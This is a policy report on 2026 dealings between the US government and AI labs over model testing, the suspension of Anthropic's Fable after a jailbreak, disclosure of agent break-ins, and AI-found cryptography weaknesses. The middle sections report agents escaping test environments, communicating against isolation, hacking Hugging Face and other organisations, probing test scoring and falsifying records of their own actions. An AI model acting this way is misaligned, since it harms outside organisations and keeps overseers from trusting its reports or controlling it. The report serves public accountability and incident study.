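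Some of this contact soon led to written commitments. On 5 May the administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, as EY noted in a client briefing. An executive order on testing was supposed to follow, but on 21 May President Trump postponed the signing indefinitely while executives he had invited were on their way to Washington. Kahn (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had played a key role in lobbying him against the order. Zuckerberg's personal access to Trump helped him block it, just as personal access had helped officials call the labs together in April.

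### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed a version of the order 12 days later. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up classified tests for hacking ability and a voluntary framework, designed with the developers, for using those tests before a release.

Suppose a lab is finishing a model that it suspects is a strong hacker. The order provides for roughly this sequence:

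1. The lab asks the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials run the classified tests, and the director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the answer is yes, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other outside partner gets it.
4. The lab and the government choose the trusted partners that will have the model next, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.
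5. The lab releases the model more widely when it chooses.

The 30 days in the order are a maximum, and they end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Press reports often wrongly described them as a minimum wait before public release. The lab can skip the sequence entirely, because the order rules out any mandatory licence or permit.

The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen would not qualify. The order also gives independent evaluators no role and lists the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, among the agencies to consult. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that Commerce was already running a voluntary testing programme. Labs therefore had to deal with two parts of the government, and OpenAI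 later asked the administration to put Commerce's specialists at the centre of the testing.

### The order against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took two of Anthropic's models off the market by other means. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

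Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the model before the government acted, according to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Amodei declined. Bessent told him he was making "a bad decision", according to a Politico story cited in Kahn's *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (2026).

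The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not specify the national security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

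Unnamed officials told reporters that Amodei had been unavailable when the White House called. Anthropic disputed this, saying he was on the phone within 75 minutes.

The following Monday, leading figures from Anthropic and the White House met to discuss a possible deal. On Wednesday 17 June, Amodei attended a working lunch at the G7 summit in France with Trump, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had sent the letter. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also there. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that they talked about a US-led effort to coordinate AI standards around the world.

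Anthropic meanwhile sent three technical staff to Washington to meet government cybersecurity officials: Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher; Logan Graham, who evaluates models for risks; and Dave Orr, who runs safeguards. Amodei stepped back from the negotiations after the first calls, and co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck took over.

The technical question was whether Amazon's method had unlocked anything new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities when given the same problems. Every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of attack code. If those tests were sound, barring foreigners from Fable did little to stop a foreign attacker, who could have used Kimi.

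Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 100 independent security experts made much the same argument in an open letter. The comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it is less reassuring about what else the method might have done. A method that works on easy problems may also work on harder ones. Officials may have had other intelligence, but Anthropic could not answer it because the letter it received gave no details.

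Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects dangerous requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The public could use Fable again the next day, 19 days after losing access.

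Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and show them its threat reports before publication, and it offered staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, but together they went further than the executive order, which covered only access to the models and only for hacking.

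### A warning from five countries

On 22 June, while both models were still offline, the agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) publicly warned that they expected frontier models to fundamentally change cyberattack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in Regan's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*. They urged organisations to replace old systems, patch their software and limit access to critical systems.

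They also recommended AI tools for defence, because such tools find weaknesses earlier. This advice was at odds with the American order, which ten days earlier had cut off Glasswing's partners from Mythos 5, the model they had been using for that purpose. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and the order, as worded, also covered its foreign staff.

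Olivia Shen, a security specialist at the University of Sydney, told CNN that small and medium-sized businesses would be "like sitting ducks". The statement covered what they should repair, but many had no access to the strongest tools for finding flaws.

### OpenAI's different treatment

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration wanted only vetted partners to have the model at first, according to DW. OpenAI worked with officials and released it widely on 9 July.

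Kahn attributes Anthropic's rougher treatment largely to politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the largest donor to a political fund supporting Trump, while Amodei had backed Trump's opponent in 2024 and deliberately avoided flattering Trump. But the timing also differed, since OpenAI could delay a model that few people were using, whereas Anthropic had already released Fable and had turned down a voluntary request to withdraw it. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that officials favoured OpenAI, though a rival might suspect it because there were no published criteria to check either decision against.

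### The framework meeting of 4 August

The testing framework was due on 1 August. On 4 August the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, hosted company staff to go through it. The Information reported that the invitation also mentioned next steps and an unspecified related event.

The companies invited included Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies also attended, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). OpenAI's Altman had discussed details of the tests at the White House the week before, so OpenAI had at least one private conversation that a smaller lab may not have had.

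OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. The day before the meeting, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve any documents about its incident, and a House committee asked Altman for a briefing.

It isn't clear how finished the framework was. A White House official had said on Monday that the details of the tests were final, but Forlini's sources described Tuesday's document as a draft. Campus Technology reported that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. The White House also did not publish the framework.

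The administration did not explain the secrecy, and Forlini could not establish whether officials were protecting national security or did not want comments from outsiders. The June order only partly justifies the secrecy, because it classifies the tests but not the framework. Publishing the hacking puzzles would let a lab train its model to do well or badly on them, but an attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing which office receives a model, how long that office has to reply and how a lab can dispute the result.

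Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, hoped for a national framework "with defined criteria, timelines" and a process that let companies release models safely and quickly. Some members of Congress wanted much more control, including a government-held "kill switch".

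On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) helped to lead the letter. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that some parts might have to stay secret. Its most practical objection was that smaller and open-source labs, unlike the largest companies, did not know the rules, so small labs could hardly prepare their models for the procedure. The signatories also argued that Congress needed to read the framework before writing laws on the same subject.

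### The accord of 29 September

After a private lunch at the White House on 29 September, Trump and six executives signed a joint commitment called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Musk, OpenAI's Brockman and Anthropic's Amodei. Trump had previously ordered federal scrutiny of Anthropic's models, and the government had lifted its controls on them three months before the signing.

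Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not accidentally break into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all three layers and receives the reviewers' reports.

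The accord therefore gave independent evaluators a role that the June order did not. It also covered biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. But according to the published descriptions, an evaluator's findings go to the company's own board, with no duty to share them with the government or another lab. If an evaluator found that one company's agents could escape a common type of test environment, it might have no way under the accord to warn another company using the same type.

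Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign the accord, although both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee could oversee the industry, but The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* said it was unclear who would serve on the committee or whether anyone would have to obey it.

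The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards. CNA reported that the administration's new task force met in November to discuss AI-powered cyberattacks and standards for reporting incidents. White House officials met the six companies again on 3 December. The task force's planned reporting system could fill a gap in the accord if it sets deadlines and passes warnings on to other labs, but the task force had not published any such rules by early December.

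### Did informal access help?

Published accounts do not give the length of any of these meetings, but each seems to have taken no more than a day. The June negotiations were a series of calls and visits over 18 days.

| Contact | Evaluators known to have taken part | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Vance's call, April | none | no measure announced |
| Bessent's meeting with banks, April | none | no measure announced |
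| Wiles, Bessent and Amodei, 17 April | none | a promise of further talks |
| Talks on Fable and Mythos, June | CAISI | a new safeguard, restored access, new commitments to the government |
| G7 lunch, 17 June | none | no known commitment |
| Framework meeting, 4 August | none | no agreement announced |
| Accord lunch, 29 September | none | six companies accept outside audits |
| Task force, November | unclear | no reporting rules published |

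The June talks produced the clearest result and were the only ones that examined a specific finding. The participants could compare Amazon's report, Anthropic's tests and CAISI's tests. The talks came close to a joint review of a dangerous finding, but they began after the government had acted.

Defenders of informal dealing can point to how quickly the government acted. Officials stopped Fable three days after its release. The written framework took two months to draft, and a government that waited for it could not have responded in June if the danger had been real. Anthropic had also spent two months warning about how dangerous Mythos was, so officials had some reason to be alarmed when another company got past the safeguards on the same underlying model. One official told Politico that a company can't warn that its product might destroy the world "and then not expect the government to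 be involved".

But the government was fast only in stopping the model, and much of the next 18 days was spent on questions that a short procedure could have settled beforehand. For example, officials could be required to send the lab the evidence in writing, and CAISI could then have two days to check whether weaker models could do the same thing. If the danger looked extreme, the government could suspend the model during those two days. This would have been nearly as fast as the June order, and the comparison with Haiku and Kimi would have come before the government decided to keep the models offline for weeks.

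The lack of a procedure also made it harder for outside experts to help. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, to examine the jailbreak research. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, dismissed the choice because her social media profile listed her pronouns and showed her in a hat supporting Democrats. Neither detail showed whether her technical judgement was right. An evaluator chosen in advance by both sides would have been harder to dismiss.

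The effect on trust between the companies is more mixed. It is unclear whether Amazon also shared the jailbreak through the Frontier Model Forum. Labs now know that a report about a rival's model can reach the White House and lead to the model being taken off the market within days. Some may become slower to show their models to other companies. Amazon and Anthropic nevertheless reviewed the report together afterwards and, with Microsoft and Google, began drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks. They wanted governments to have an agreed standard for when to act, which officials had lacked on 12 June.

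## The 2026 agent break-ins and how the labs disclosed them

In June 2026, while Anthropic was negotiating with the White House over Fable, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI did not record the break-in until August and did not tell Australia until September. Four more cases became known between July and September, involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. All five began in tests of the models.

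No joint review of any of the five is publicly known. Each lab investigated its own agents and decided for itself whom to tell and when.

### Who knew what, and when

The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious. OpenAI's agents took control of some of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained access to the company's messaging platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the Australian case, an agent researching medical spending reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

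Three of Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems. In the worst case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 changed another company's internal systems, according to unnamed sources cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems and, according to Google, did no damage.

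| Case | Break-in | Lab learned of it | Affected party heard | Public heard | Days from break-in to public | Days the lab knew before the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 or 21 July | 21 July | 10 | 1 |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 97 | at least 43 |
| Anthropic: three organisations | from April | 24 July | from 27 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 | 6 |
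| Meta: one company | unclear | late July | unclear | 5 August | unknown | about 7 |
| Google: three companies | May | late July | unclear | 18 September | 110 to 140 | about 50 |

Where a lab gave only a month, the range covers the earliest and latest possible dates. Anthropic's range applies to its earliest break-in.

The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the break-in to OpenAI's email, but it uses the American date for the break-in and the Australian date for the email. In Australian time, the gap was 83 days. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) puts the break-in on 18 July, which is probably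 an error for 18 June.

OpenAI looks quickest in the Hugging Face case partly because its victim had already gone public. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that the company already had. That conversation connected Hugging Face's evidence of the attack with OpenAI's evidence about the agents.

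### One contractor, several labs

Meta, Google and Anthropic all traced their break-ins to tests involving Irregular, an Israeli company that runs hacking tests for AI developers. Anthropic named Irregular as its partner in all three of its incidents. In each lab's case, the models had internet access that the testers had not meant to give them.

Meta attributed the error to Irregular, according to Reuters (2026). Anthropic instead described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said that either company could have caught it by checking the setup or reading the records more carefully.

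Irregular also took part in tests behind similar incidents at OpenAI, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI later said these incidents were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular was therefore working with four competing labs and was better placed than any of them to see a pattern. But Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet access until Anthropic's own review in July.

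That review began on 23 July, two days after the public statement from OpenAI that Anthropic says prompted it. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* includes a comment from Irregular that it had notified "all relevant labs" in late July.

The warning therefore seems to have reached Google through a rival and a contractor within about ten days of OpenAI's statement. All four labs belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but none of these accounts mentions its information-sharing channel. The labs may have shared something through it privately, but Anthropic credits OpenAI's public statement and Google credits Irregular.

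### What an earlier warning might have changed

Nobody can rerun the summer with better communication, so any answer is an inference from the dates.

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the internet when it should not have been able to. When Anthropic searched its own test records for the same thing in July, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified all three incidents by the second day. If OpenAI had immediately asked the other labs to do this search in May, Anthropic could probably have found the April break-ins in early June, and Irregular could then have closed the gap for its other clients. Google's break-ins would perhaps have happened already, but the three companies could have heard about them nearly two months sooner.

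However, OpenAI was in no position to send that warning, so a channel between labs would not have helped much. Its security staff opened an investigation on 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, but the leaders of that response did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. They had the affected system rebuilt, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

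Anthropic had a clearer opportunity. It stopped all its own hacking tests on 23 July, and by 24 July it knew that its Mythos 5 model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test. UK AISI was testing the same model, and between 25 and 28 July its agents, most of them running on Mythos 5, took the unsanctioned actions that the institute later reported.

Anthropic's account doesn't mention any warning to UK AISI before then. If Anthropic had written on 24 July to everyone testing Mythos 5, the institute might have disconnected its agents from the internet in time. It might also have carried on, since it had deliberately given them internet access and had not stopped after OpenAI's public statement three days earlier. But news about the model it was testing would have been harder to ignore than news about another company's model.

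### The August inquiries

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, published a separate one. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the other was 91, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike and contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour to training runs in May and accepted that it should have responded sooner to some early signs. It had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

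OpenAI has since made such monitoring compulsory for its most capable models when they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also includes a plan to centralise its incident response, which addresses the confusion of early July. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports security specialists' complaint that the company did not specify what standards the rest of the industry should adopt.

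The outside inquiry had the narrower purpose of understanding what the agents did and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for a single two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. The researchers then raised questions about the data, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. After they pointed out that the data was still incomplete, OpenAI invited them again for 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set.

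They received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised that they were going beyond their task and took part anyway.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. Many had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly expected the scoring software to also check how they had got them. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore have done little to stop these agents.

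In about 7% of the transcripts assessed, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications were small, but an investigator who relied on transcripts alone could miss a larger one.

Wijk and colleagues are frank about the limits of their work:

- OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July. The earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own network were outside it, as was the way the company had handled the incident.
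- The transcripts were so long that the researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. A small share of the relevant activity was missing from the data.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note this.
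- They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.
- They knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders again, and say that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions.

The most important gap is in what outsiders know about how OpenAI handled the incident. They have only the company's account of why nobody connected the signs in May with the outage in July, because METR and Redwood neither saw that account before publication nor checked it.

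UK AISI's report of 4 August allows a rough comparison of the two models involved in its own incident. Of AISI's 122 test runs, 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos took unsanctioned actions in nine of its runs (about 21%) and Sol in one (about 3%). These rates probably exaggerate the difference between the models, because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

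The institute found no real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it. Before publishing, it told GitHub, where the agents had been most active. It said it was investigating further with Anthropic and OpenAI, and accepted that as models improved, it had been too slow to reconsider whether agents should have open internet access.

Together, these inquiries involved a government institute, several labs, evaluators and one victim, but never all at once. METR came closest to seeing evidence from across the organisations. It had examined OpenAI's records, Anthropic planned to give it all the relevant transcripts, and UK AISI intended to bring it in too. It is unclear whether the Anthropic and UK AISI reviews have been completed, or whether METR could combine what it learned from all three. METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically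 and open the most serious to independent investigation, according to The Decoder, which adds that METR had already documented dozens more across the major labs.

### The reasons for delay

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs, and took at least 29 days to report it. It attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. A search that large must produce many false leads, and a company would want to be sure before telling a government that it had hacked one of its websites. Three days after identifying its incidents, Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, and it corrected details later.

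Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay and method of OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI had emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability", so staff might easily have taken it for an ordinary report from a researcher. They first saw it nearly 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber officials.

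Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, acknowledged that the agency checked the inbox only once a day. She also said the government was not confident it understood what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. OpenAI had offered one in its first email. Of the 97 days between the break-in and the announcement, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in, at least 29 while it checked the facts, and 14 after it sent the email. Albanese's criticism of the company is strongest for the time it spent checking the facts.

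On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases, which did not include the Medicare break-in. Tom's Hardware reports that, under the framework, cases that affect an outside organisation go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying the public announcement makes sense, since criminals could use a weakness before its owner had repaired it, but this does not justify a delay in telling the owner.

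Google kept its case from the public for longer after learning of it, and confirmed it only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. It told Rediff's sources that disclosure was unnecessary because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped when it realised its mistake. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to find weaknesses in its systems and pays them for it. The comparison is poor because these three had not invited anyone to look.

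A better defence for Google is that it and Irregular had contacted the affected companies, and that the other labs already knew about the underlying fault. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* quotes Google's security chief as saying that Google had also worked on changes to the testing process. An earlier announcement would therefore have done little to fix the fault, but governments and customers would have learned that the problem extended to a fourth lab.

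Meta explained less. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) noted that the company's statement was very brief and vague. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts, but it is unclear whether it has published one.

Katie Moussouris, the security executive whom Anthropic had consulted in June, was more troubled by how long the labs took to notice. She said in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that she was "taken aback" that they had not been watching the tests as they ran. The dates support her concern, because in the Anthropic and Google cases, and probably the Medicare one, more than half the delay came before the lab knew anything had happened. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not shorten that part of the delay.

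### The letter, the security meeting and Australia's plan

On 27 August, the day after the Hugging Face reports, more than 100 organisations published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, along with security companies and banks. The signatories warned of a "limited window", perhaps only months, to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. They asked organisations to share threat intelligence and judge progress by how many organisations had protection and how quickly they contained attacks.

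The signatories also wanted governments to coordinate their defences, and frontier developers to provide money, training and access to models. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* points out that they named no sums. The published accounts also mention no promise to tell the victims of agent break-ins within a fixed time. When the letter appeared, Google had known about the Gemini break-ins for about a month, and OpenAI about the Medicare portal incident for at least 15 days. The public knew about neither, and OpenAI had not yet told Australia.

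OpenAI then invited roughly 300 corporate security chiefs to a meeting at its headquarters on 3 September. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement*, reported that morning that the aim was to get AI tools to people who defend computer systems, including those at public services and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was due to announce wider access for such organisations. Sabin cautioned that many of them lack the money and staff to use the tools.

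The meeting brought together people who could repair vulnerable systems, a group the other forums of 2026 often left out. But it was about future defence, and nothing in the advance report suggests that guests would examine the July attack or that other labs would attend. It does not seem to be the meeting that OpenAI had promised in August to hold with national institutes, evaluators and rivals. The White House meeting of 4 August was about testing models before release, rather than the July attack.

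The Australian government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI incidents and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. It also plans to make AI companies report break-ins by their agents to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, according to a digest by the think tank ASPI (2026). In early October the government hoped to introduce the law before the end of the year, but Information Age now expects it in 2027. OpenAI has apologised and offered technical support, credits for defensive work and its own taskforce to recommend better incident reporting.

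The second report would be useful even if a company notified its victim promptly. A specialist agency is less likely to leave an admission from an AI lab unread in a general inbox, and it can check whether the same agent has entered other systems. With a 72-hour limit like New York's, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare break-in by about 15 August, nearly four weeks before it did. But the published outline includes no deadline and no duty to warn other labs. Those labs would still have to learn of a break-in from the press or a shared contractor unless the directorate passed the warning on.

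## The cryptography findings of November and December 2026

In autumn 2026, AI models were finding weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption, and several labs took their findings to the US government before the public heard about them. Australia, by contrast, had learned of the Medicare break-in from an email to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The labs had much less to be embarrassed about this time, because no agent had broken into anything, but any repairs to encryption that proved necessary would take years.

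### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it. Online banking, email and messaging apps depend on it, as AFP explains in The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. Cryptography, the field of mathematics behind encryption, also lets a phone check that a website belongs to a bank, or that a software update came from the phone's maker.

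Two computers that have never been in contact need a way to agree on a secret key while strangers may be listening. The older methods use calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. RSA, one of the most widely used, relies on multiplication. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but finding the two numbers from 3,233 takes longer. If the product has more than 600 digits, no publicly known method could find them in a useful time on an ordinary computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which Bitcoin uses, relies on a different one-way problem.

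Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because experts have spent decades looking for shortcuts and failed, so an AI model that is very good at mathematics is a new kind of test of that trust. A large enough quantum computer, which uses the behaviour of subatomic particles to do some calculations far faster, would break both methods. No such machine exists yet, but spies can store encrypted messages now and read them when one does.

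The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, runs on ordinary computers but is based on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. The US standards institute, NIST, has adopted two main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a pencil mark is easy on a sheet of graph paper, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in hundreds of dimensions.

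Switching to post-quantum encryption takes a lot of engineering. In *Prepping for post-quantum*, written for Cloudflare, Patton and Schwabe (2025) report that two computers must exchange 2,272 bytes to agree on a key with ML-KEM, compared with 64 bytes with a modern elliptic-curve method. Cloudflare carries a large share of the world's web traffic, and by 2025 more than 35% of the human traffic it handled already used post-quantum encryption.

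### From HAWK to OpenAI's warning

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped develop better attacks on HAWK, an experimental post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for two parties who already share a key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full version's safety margin.

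Neither result required anyone to change a working system. HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. This was a good outcome for coordinated testing, because the weakness was found before anyone depended on the scheme. The AES result took longer to confirm. Claude developed the attack in about a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. If models start to produce such results often, labs may run short of people who can check them.

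In September Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, used Claude and up to 2,048 specialised processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. Keys in normal use are more than twice as long and far harder to break.

A month later, researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of the web. One team had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's maintainers issued emergency patches on 21 October, but attempts to exploit the flaws surged and some organisations took their sites offline.

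OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had this episode in mind when he messaged staff in November. He reportedly told researchers to stop giving the company's models mathematical problems whose answers could break encryption, and warned that a breakthrough might "melt the internet". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* attributes the account to The Information, which reviewed the message. OpenAI has not confirmed it. The company reportedly restricted its cryptography work to people who needed to know, but did not end it.

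Chen's caution makes sense if a lab can't be sure of keeping a discovery secret. Banks would need months to test any replacement with their payment processors, and a leak during that time would help only attackers. But OpenAI has released models that anyone can download, so an outsider might use one to find the same weakness and post it online. A lab that had stopped looking for weaknesses might then have no more warning than anyone else.

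### Two weeks of private review

Anthropic kept looking for cryptography findings. On 16 November it privately gave several cryptographers the draft of a new result on lattices that its unreleased Claude models had found. It also sent drafts to the US government.

The next day, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a workshop on lattices, hosted by computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan, according to CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped*. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that researchers learned of the finding after the workshop. It is unclear whether anyone presented it there.

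The secret began to leak within ten days:

- **Thursday 26 November:** *Nature* published a story speculating about a devastating cryptographic breakthrough.
- **Friday 27 November:** Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote that labs would soon release a major theoretical result. He said it would not endanger systems in use, but added that he had heard rumours of more dangerous ones.
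- **Saturday 28 November:** The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had seen no specific information about an immediate practical threat. A website for a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), appeared that weekend.
- **Sunday 29 November:** Weis posted a link to the website with nothing but the group's name. He later explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement.
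- **Monday 30 November:** Anthropic published four papers, and the group published its assessment.

The website made the rumours worse. On it, the group said it advised on "how to disclose a break" and listed one statement as "forthcoming". Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) noted that the statement had not appeared by Sunday afternoon. Readers could see that 21 eminent cryptographers were about to announce something, but they could not tell that it was harmless. The group could have avoided this by launching the site and the statement together.

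### What the review group is

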